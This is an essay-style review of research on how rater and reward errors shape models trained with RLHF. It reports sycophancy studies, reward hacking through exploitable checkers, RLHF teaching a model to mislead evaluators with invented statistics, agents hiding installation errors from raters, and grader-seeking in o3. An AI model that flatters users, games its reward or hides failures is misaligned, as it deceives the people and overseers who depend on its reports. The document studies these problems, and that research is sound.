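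The image experiments don't contradict his point about regular errors. With 100 random labels for each correct one, the right digit still got about 11% of the labels and each wrong digit about 10%. Rolnick and colleagues found that their networks also coped with noise that favoured particular wrong digits, but only while the right digit stayed the most common label. Their noise could depend on the digit but never on the particular image, so a 7 with a bar through it was no more likely to get a wrong label than any other 7. If people misread most barred 7s as another digit, a network could learn to do the same.

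Burns and colleagues tested this difference using sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they quickly learned to reproduce errors that fell on the longest questions. What a student learns from its supervisor therefore depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

Reinforcement learning raises the stakes, because the model can search for answers that earn a mistaken reward. The best evidence comes from automatic checkers of mathematics and code. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward, and ρ⁻ the chance that a correct answer fails to earn it. The difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers is then

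J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If errors are random, training still pushes the model towards correct answers when J is above zero, though more slowly, and towards wrong answers when J is below zero. When both error rates are equal, J is zero at an error rate of 50%, the same threshold as in Condorcet's vote.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, and J doesn't explain why. Models evidently differ in how much noise they tolerate, even when it is random.

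A model can't learn to exploit random errors, but it may learn to exploit regular ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to do arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did most of the sums correctly, though it stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen.

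The same thing happens with errors that nobody planted. In one study in the review, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened the way reasoning typically does, and 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Wrongly rejecting correct answers does less damage. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers in a certain format, the model switched formats and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) also reports that rewarding wrong answers does much more harm than failing to reward right ones.

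A rater's false belief about knuckles produces consistent errors, but a model can exploit them only when someone asks about knuckles. Gupta and Joshi found that errors tied to particular questions tend to reduce accuracy gradually or stay contained. A rater's preference for a confident tone could be worse, because the model can use that tone in any answer.

On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky is right that models learn regular errors and sometimes exploit them. None of these experiments tests his claim that the result would eventually be fatal. Some regular errors only slowed training or stopped it early, and the drift penalty in RLHF limits how far training can move a model toward answers that earn mistaken approval.

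### Do weak models make human mistakes?

The weak-to-strong experiments used small models in place of human supervisors, which may have made the problem look easier than it is. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold with human supervisors, because pretraining gives a language model a lot of practice at predicting what people would say. The students had no similar practice with small models' errors.

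One extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then easily copy its supervisor, and it did. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers had recovered about 80% of the gap on the original tasks, but recovered only about 5% in this test.

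Small models may also be worse supervisors than people in one respect, because they tend to have the same weaknesses as their students. *CritICL* (2026) compared how often different types of failure occur in weak and strong models from the same family. The rankings of the most common failures were very similar, with correlations of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. A human supervisor might catch some mistakes that every model in a family tends to make.

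Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test, in which third graders (aged about eight or nine) would supervise a strong model. The children's mistakes would at least be human ones, and adults could easily check the answers.

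## Which of the raters' mistakes have been found in trained models?

Small models can't show what happens when a supervisor has human habits, such as trusting a confident tone, so researchers have compared people's ratings with the behaviour of the models trained on them. A model can copy a habit, so that raters who like confident answers end up with a confident model. It can also exploit the habit by learning to give wrong answers that raters will approve. Ratings also can't teach a model to distinguish good answers from bad ones if the raters can't do so themselves.

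Finding the same mistake in raters and in a model doesn't prove that the ratings caused the model's mistake, because the model also learned from text written by people who make the same mistake. The most convincing experiments change only the ratings or the reward, but much of the best-known evidence doesn't come from experiments like these.

### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters miss errors when an answer sounds confident. They told several models to answer either assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't, and hid this instruction from the raters. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

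The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' judgments are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing for.

Quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). In a separate experiment on 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would presumably score a refusal lower than a false answer.

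The evidence that this bias reaches trained models is weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary. The models came from different companies and learned from different text, so RLHF is only one possible cause. Huang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found many more confident errors afterwards. This also suggests that the bias reaches trained models, but they measured probabilities, not tone.

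### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with their false beliefs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now several generations old. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

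The researchers also asked the assistants to discuss famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with the mistake, even though each could name the right poet when asked directly. This fits the earlier evidence that feedback changes a model's answers more than its stored knowledge.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 ratings in terms of 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic each answer was, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. When the researchers selected answers with the reward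 model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault, so a later study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), took into account whether the user was right. It examined three collections of ratings: Anthropic's, votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare two models' answers), and Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

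| Source of ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement overall, but only slightly, and often when the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured answers that endorsed users' mistaken views about morals and relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified agreement could teach a model the cruder lesson that agreeing is rewarded. They didn't train a model on these ratings, so they couldn't test this.

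Fourteen finished models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, differed widely in sycophancy. The share of answers that wrongly agreed with the user ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, which suggests that training on human feedback doesn't make sycophancy unavoidable. Adding a one-paragraph description of the user before the question raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average. The ratings used in training were the same in both cases, so the amount of sycophancy also depends on what a model is told about the user.

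How does a slight preference among raters become a habit in a model? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out from the formula for the best policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with probability p before reinforcement learning. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that agree and m₀ the average over the answers that don't, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty, as before. After ideal training, the probability of agreeing is

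p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If m₁ is twice m₀, a model that agreed with the user 20% of the time will agree 33% of the time, but a model that almost always corrected the user will hardly change, going from 1% agreement to about 2%.

The exponential gives extra weight to answers with very high rewards, especially when β is small. So even if corrections receive higher rewards on average, a few agreeable answers with exceptionally high rewards can make m₁ larger. Weak training might then reduce sycophancy while stronger training with the same reward model increases it. Shapira and colleagues also measured rewards across several models and datasets, in some cases after deliberately biasing the ratings. Agreeable answers often received higher rewards than corrections, and the gap between them predicted whether the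 model became more or less sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

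Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off". But it did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' and launched the model. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

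This is probably the clearest case of rater error reaching a widely used product, but it is weak evidence about hired raters. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users judging answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. OpenAI also changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Its main reward signal may have held sycophancy in check.

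### Wrong answers that win approval

A sycophantic model repeats an error the user has already made. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model better at getting people to accept its own errors, which would be a worse problem.

They used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators could run the program and earned more for correct verdicts.

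The reading model trained against one of two reward models, one learned from Chatbot Arena votes and the other from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. True accuracy barely improved in any of the three versions, but the evaluators approved the model's work more often.

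| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

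The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they hadn't become careless. After RLHF, the model invented statistics that sounded authoritative and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

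As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This comparison traces the misleading answers to the reward rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

The flaw in the reward, however, may not have come from the human raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut each story to about a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. In a rerun of the original experiment, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question. The model had no reliable way to answer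 correctly, so it could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, so most of the gain came from giving the models the full stories.

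The retest covered only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has checked whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. The programming task had a milder form of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they argue that many companies also have to shorten their texts. They say they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long article either.

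The second point has some merit. A rater who knows nothing about warfarin is much like a judge who hasn't read the story. But Wen and colleagues' model wasn't given most of the story either, whereas an ordinary model may well have learned about warfarin from medical texts. It could then win approval with true answers, if raters can recognise at least part of the truth. So the experiment shows that RLHF can teach a model to persuade raters when neither has access to the facts, but it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary training.

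*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compares answers from before and after RLHF. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace test set, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements).

### Differences that raters don't notice

Suppose one answer about a drug contains an error that no rater can detect, and raters choose evenly between it and a correct answer. The two answers then get equal rewards, so ideal training preserves the relative odds the model learned from text. But if the faulty answer is better written, raters will prefer it in most comparisons, and training will make the model more likely to give the faulty answer.

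Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, one person scored an exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent.

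In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, so these inconsistencies would not average out as random ones mostly would. Removing those raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. A reward model trained on the full set of ratings might therefore treat some dangerous requests as harmless because some raters hadn't recognised what was being requested.

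That is only one reading of the result. A rater who gives everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so consistent raters aren't necessarily accurate. Dropping raters at random would also flip some close votes. The figure applies only to harm ratings in PluriHarms, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a choice-blindness experiment, a method from psychology. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one, then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star over an answer that said Lucifer is a planet. When shown the rejected answer, this participant praised it for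 giving "specific and accurate information".

This result shows that a rater's explanation is poor evidence of why they preferred an answer, which matters if developers use written reasons to check quality. It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, and participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they explained their choices. A more direct sign of unreliable ratings is that Wu's participants agreed with the original raters of the same answers only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

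Wu also tested how bad ratings affect reward models, by reversing some of the choices in Anthropic's data. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered a small reward model's accuracy on the usual test by only 0.9 points, which a developer would probably not notice. Which choices were reversed mattered more. Reversing the 30% where the two answers were closest, which is also where people are most likely to be unsure, nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned. Reversing the 30% with the clearest winners did much less damage.

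When half the choices were reversed, the ratings carried no information, yet the reward model's scores followed answer length more closely than with clean data (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16). So where a blind spot leaves raters' choices with no useful signal, the reward model may score answers on something irrelevant, and training will then shift the model's original odds toward answers with that feature.

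### Are the ratings to blame?

Shapira and colleagues describe the earlier evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as mostly observational. A researcher can get stronger evidence by planting a known error in the ratings, because any difference in the resulting model must come from that error.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, simulated raters who make well-known errors of reasoning. In one classic example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. It can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers paired correct answers to such questions with typically biased ones, and had the simulated raters prefer the biased answer three times out of four. Ordinary training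 on these ratings pushed the model towards the biased answers.

They then changed how much each rating counted. An AI judge estimated the probability D that bias had influenced a choice, and the researchers multiplied the difference in rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula by

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a rating starts to lose its influence and k sets how sharply it does so. A choice that looks unbiased gets a weight near 1, and a suspicious one gets a weight closer to 0. With this change, the trained model chose the unbiased answer more often, even though most of the ratings were still biased. The experiment shows that biased ratings can produce a biased model, but not how often they do, because the researchers decided how biased their simulated raters would be.

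Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a comparable test on AI graders. They gave a grader pairs of instructions, one favouring a value such as supportiveness or social harmony and the other favouring its opposite, and trained a small Llama model under each instruction. The models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when the instructions favoured the value and 36.9% when they opposed it. The grader's instructions caused this difference, but the effect is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, favouring a value sometimes increased wrong agreement and sometimes reduced it.

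There is also good evidence that feedback makes models more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If models simply absorbed their raters' misconceptions, InstructGPT should have repeated them on this test. Some of the improvement may have come from an earlier stage of training, before any ratings, in which the model imitated answers written by contractors. But in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, a single model's accuracy rose by 23 points during reinforcement learning alone, with the reward coming from a model of ordinary people's preferences.

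These results are compatible with the failures. Sharma and colleagues found that people usually, but not always, prefer a truthful answer to a well-written sycophantic one. Ratings therefore tend to improve accuracy on questions where raters can recognise the right answer. They do harm mainly where raters can't recognise it and instead judge the answer by something else, such as its tone or its agreement with the user.

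### Would more diverse raters help?

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that developers should recruit raters from a wider range of backgrounds. They draw on philosophers of science such as Helen Longino, who see knowledge as the product of a community whose members correct one another. People often can't see their own assumptions until someone with a different background questions them. Primatologists, for example, long described males as the ones who shaped social hierarchies, and recognized the active role of females only when more women entered the field.

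The argument for mixed panels of raters is about accuracy as well as fairness, and it is strongest for errors that come from a shared background. Many people in South Korea have believed that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can kill you. A panel of Korean raters might share that error, but most raters elsewhere would not, so a mixed panel would usually reject it. The same should apply to many political and religious assumptions.

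More diverse raters would help less with misconceptions that are common everywhere, or with errors that come from the task itself. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes to check a claim against a long passage, and people from other countries would have had the same limit. The preference for confident answers may also be widespread, but Hosking and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, so their results can't show whether it is. Raters' backgrounds don't seem to explain who rates inconsistently either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

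In the one encouraging comparison, ratings from Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, showed the weakest preference for agreement of the three collections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest representative panels as a remedy partly for this reason. But the collections also used different instructions and conversations, so the raters' backgrounds may not explain the result.

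The kinds of differences among a panel's raters also matter. The InstructGPT raters who answered a survey about themselves came from ten countries, but none had a doctorate and none was over 64. For a question about drug interactions, one pharmacist would have helped more than raters from ten more countries. González Barman and colleagues ask whether raters should have to meet some standard of competence and which differences between people matter most, but they don't claim to have the answers.

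A well-chosen panel can't help if the training method ignores its best-informed member. If nine raters wrongly prefer one answer about a drug and only a pharmacist prefers the other, the wrong answer earns the higher reward, just as the false answer about knuckles did. González Barman and colleagues want methods that preserve minority views instead of averaging them away. In this case, the developers would also have to know that the dissenting rater was a pharmacist.

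## Do correct ratings teach a model the truth, or what raters would believe?

Suppose raters judge every answer in the training data correctly. A model could then earn top ratings either by giving its own best estimate of the truth or by working out what the raters would believe and saying that. Nobody could tell the two habits apart during training. They would lead to different answers later, when a user asked about a drug interaction that the raters would have got wrong.

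A model that answers with what its evaluator would judge true is an evaluation simulator. Researchers call the task of getting a model to report its own best estimate "eliciting latent knowledge". "Latent" here means that the knowledge concerns facts the people asking can't observe.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of machinery too complicated for its owners to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for plans that should score well. Some of those plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it while the camera keeps showing a picture of it.

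To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The owners therefore add an extra output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train the reporter only on simple plans, where people can tell what happened, and they hope it will be just as accurate on complicated ones.

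Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has computed and puts it into the owners' terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in the room, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the footage and the plan to predict what a person would conclude. On simple plans, the two give the same answers, so they get the same training score. When a plan involves hidden tampering, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

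Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they considered it a problem that training could produce the simulator, even though they found it plausible that translation would be the more natural solution. They also considered adding more cameras, but didn't want to rely on ever more sensors to catch an AI that was searching for ways around them.

### Honest answers and true ones

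Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this problem into mathematics. Let Y be the fact that someone asks about and x everything the model can observe. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

P(Y = y | x) ≥ P(Y = y′ | x) for every other possible answer y′

where P stands for the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. An honest answer is therefore the model's best guess, which may be wrong. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make a false call honestly. So will a referee who wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes and ignores their correct reports.

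Friedl and colleagues proved that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information to identify the answer. Rewarding true answers should then also reward honesty, provided the rater can recognise the truth.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer judges the code, and the model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the engineer's verdict and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer makes a learnable mistake if, for some question in training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable true answer, given what the model can observe. According to their first theorem, every "robustly capable" model, meaning one that follows the best possible policy under every training condition, is then an evaluation simulator.

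Suppose the engineer misses a certain kind of bug in 80% of the programs that contain it. A model that recognises the bug gets the reward 80% of the time if it labels such a program correct and 20% of the time if it labels it incorrect, so its best policy is to give the false label. If the engineer missed the bug only 20% of the time, at random, the honest label would earn more. Under this definition, only predictable human mistakes favour the simulator, whereas Christiano and colleagues had written that any mistake would. Shared errors, like the common belief about knuckles, are predictable in this sense, and most independent errors are not.

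The theorem assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the model perceives its inputs correctly, and that its answer affects only its own reward. The requirement of perfect capability probably matters most in practice, because real models fall short of the best policy. A strong drift penalty can keep a model giving mostly true answers even when most raters prefer false ones, as in the knuckle example.

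An evaluation simulator can also be right about nearly everything, because its answers differ from the honest ones only where the evaluator would be wrong. A simulator of a good pharmacist, for example, would be a useful source on drugs.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even careful raters can make predictable mistakes. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who weigh the evidence sensibly but see only part of what the model did.

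In their example, an AI agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can now try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log. A successful installation appears in the log. A failed one also appears unless the agent has added a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have failed and hidden the failure.

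A success is worth 11 to the rater, stopping is worth 1, a visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden failure is worth −5. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a silent log thinks stopping and a hidden failure are equally likely. That rater values a silent log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is higher than the −4 for a visible failure.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
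|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and leaves errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent to maximize the value in the last column, so the agent learns to hide errors, even though the rater would have preferred to see them. Hiding errors gives the highest value unless the rater thinks that more than five in six logs with no error message come from failed runs.

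A very suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater believes that 90% of silent logs hide a failure. The agent should stop, which is worth 1, but stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater values at −4.4. An open attempt, where the rater can see everything that happens, is worth −2.5 on average. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

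Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They proved that if the same events always look the same to the rater, at least one must occur whenever ideal RLHF chooses a policy that isn't truly the best over one that is. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model.

A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved would avoid both problems, because they would know how many silent logs hid a failure. Real raters don't know this, so Lang and colleagues gave the training algorithm an exact description of what the rater believed on seeing each log. The agent then found the best policy in three of four test cases, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

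The case in the table still failed. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so we can't tell from the rater's choices how much the rater values each kind of success. In general, let G be the true values of everything that might happen, and let G′ be any set of changes to those values that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. If such changes exist, a rater with values G + G′ would make exactly the same choices as one with values G, so no amount of feedback can distinguish the two.

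### Can a model correct for its raters' mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a person's behaviour doesn't contain enough information to separate their mistakes from what they want. So a model that can predict its raters' mistakes may still be unable to subtract them and work out what the raters wanted.

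They describe a person by a set of aims, R, and a planner, p, which turns aims into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. The behaviour is then p(R), and the task is to recover R by watching it. Take a rater who always prefers the answer that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Several pairs of aims and planners fit:

- The rater wants true answers and has a false belief about joints.
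- The rater wants answers that blame knuckle cracking and is perfectly good at choosing them.
- The rater wants answers that clear knuckle cracking of blame and chooses the wrong one every time.
- The rater wants nothing in particular and chooses out of habit.

Each pair fits every choice the rater will ever make, so more ratings can't rule any of them out. An assistant that has to act on this evidence has no safe option either. Whatever it does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss under some set of aims that fits the evidence.

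When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the aims and the planner. The odd explanations are short because they need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. Reversing both the aims and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it, also adds almost no length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting examples, that a realistic explanation is longer because it needs more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. The whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language.

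Yet people judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong. One such assumption is that raters want medical answers to be true. If a developer assumes this, the ratings about knuckles look like errors. Horter and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they used an AI judge to reduce the weight of ratings that looked biased.

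A base model has probably learned many such assumptions from people's writing about each other's mistakes. But ordinary RLHF rewards the model for matching the ratings, and doesn't reward it for using those assumptions to correct the ratings.

### When raters make no mistakes in training

Friedl and colleagues' second theorem applies even if the engineer labels every program in training correctly and makes mistakes only on programs outside the training conditions, such as ones with a deliberately hidden, subtle bug.

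In training, exactly the same policies are optimal whether the reward is for giving true labels or for matching the engineer's verdicts. A model that always tries to match the engineer's verdict therefore performs perfectly in training but gives dishonest answers about the hidden bugs. By the theorem, a training strategy that doesn't favor one capable model over another may produce this one.

A strategy is "indifferent" between two models here if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. With that definition, the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise, since developers who can't rule out an evaluation simulator can't be sure of avoiding one. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. That follows only if all such strategies are indifferent, but real training may favour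 one kind of model.

The theorem also gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. That depends partly on inductive bias, a training method's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. One reason to expect honesty is that the model has already learned many facts from text and may only need to report them. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found that the difference between how models internally represent true and false statements hardly changed after post-training. But Burns and colleagues warned that a base model's practice at predicting people may make human supervisors especially easy to imitate.

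The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest feedback based on a model's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include a related proposal, which uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical camera footage. The diamond is safe in one world, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. A pure simulator wouldn't earn that reward, but a reporter might earn it by reacting to some other difference between the worlds.

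### Which way do models go?

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a model that gives an evaluator's wrong answers still encodes the right ones. They trained 96 small models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

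The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They used only prompts with Alice's name for training and tested the probes on prompts with Bob's. The probes mostly still tracked the correct answer, even though the models were now giving Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75% of the gap on average, but only about 40% on a set of science questions.

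These models encoded the truth even while simulating Bob, which is encouraging for methods that look inside a model. But their training had also rewarded them for correct answers to Alice. A model whose raters all share Bob's mistakes gets no such reward, so it might keep less of the truth or encode it in a form that is harder to read. Mallen and colleagues also told their models which evaluator to imitate, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn to simulate an evaluator without being told which one.

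More recent evidence comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model put more weight on satisfying its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

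A model that follows its grader's preferences behaves just like one that follows its users' preferences when those preferences match. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. Any difference in the code the copies then wrote showed whose preference they followed. The researchers trained other copies on documents about a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

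The swap was necessary because models tend to act as if different authorities agree. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership wanted that style too, and adopted it.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The side o3 took in conflicts between users, the leadership and European law changed little, so the trend was mostly specific to the grader.

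One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task.

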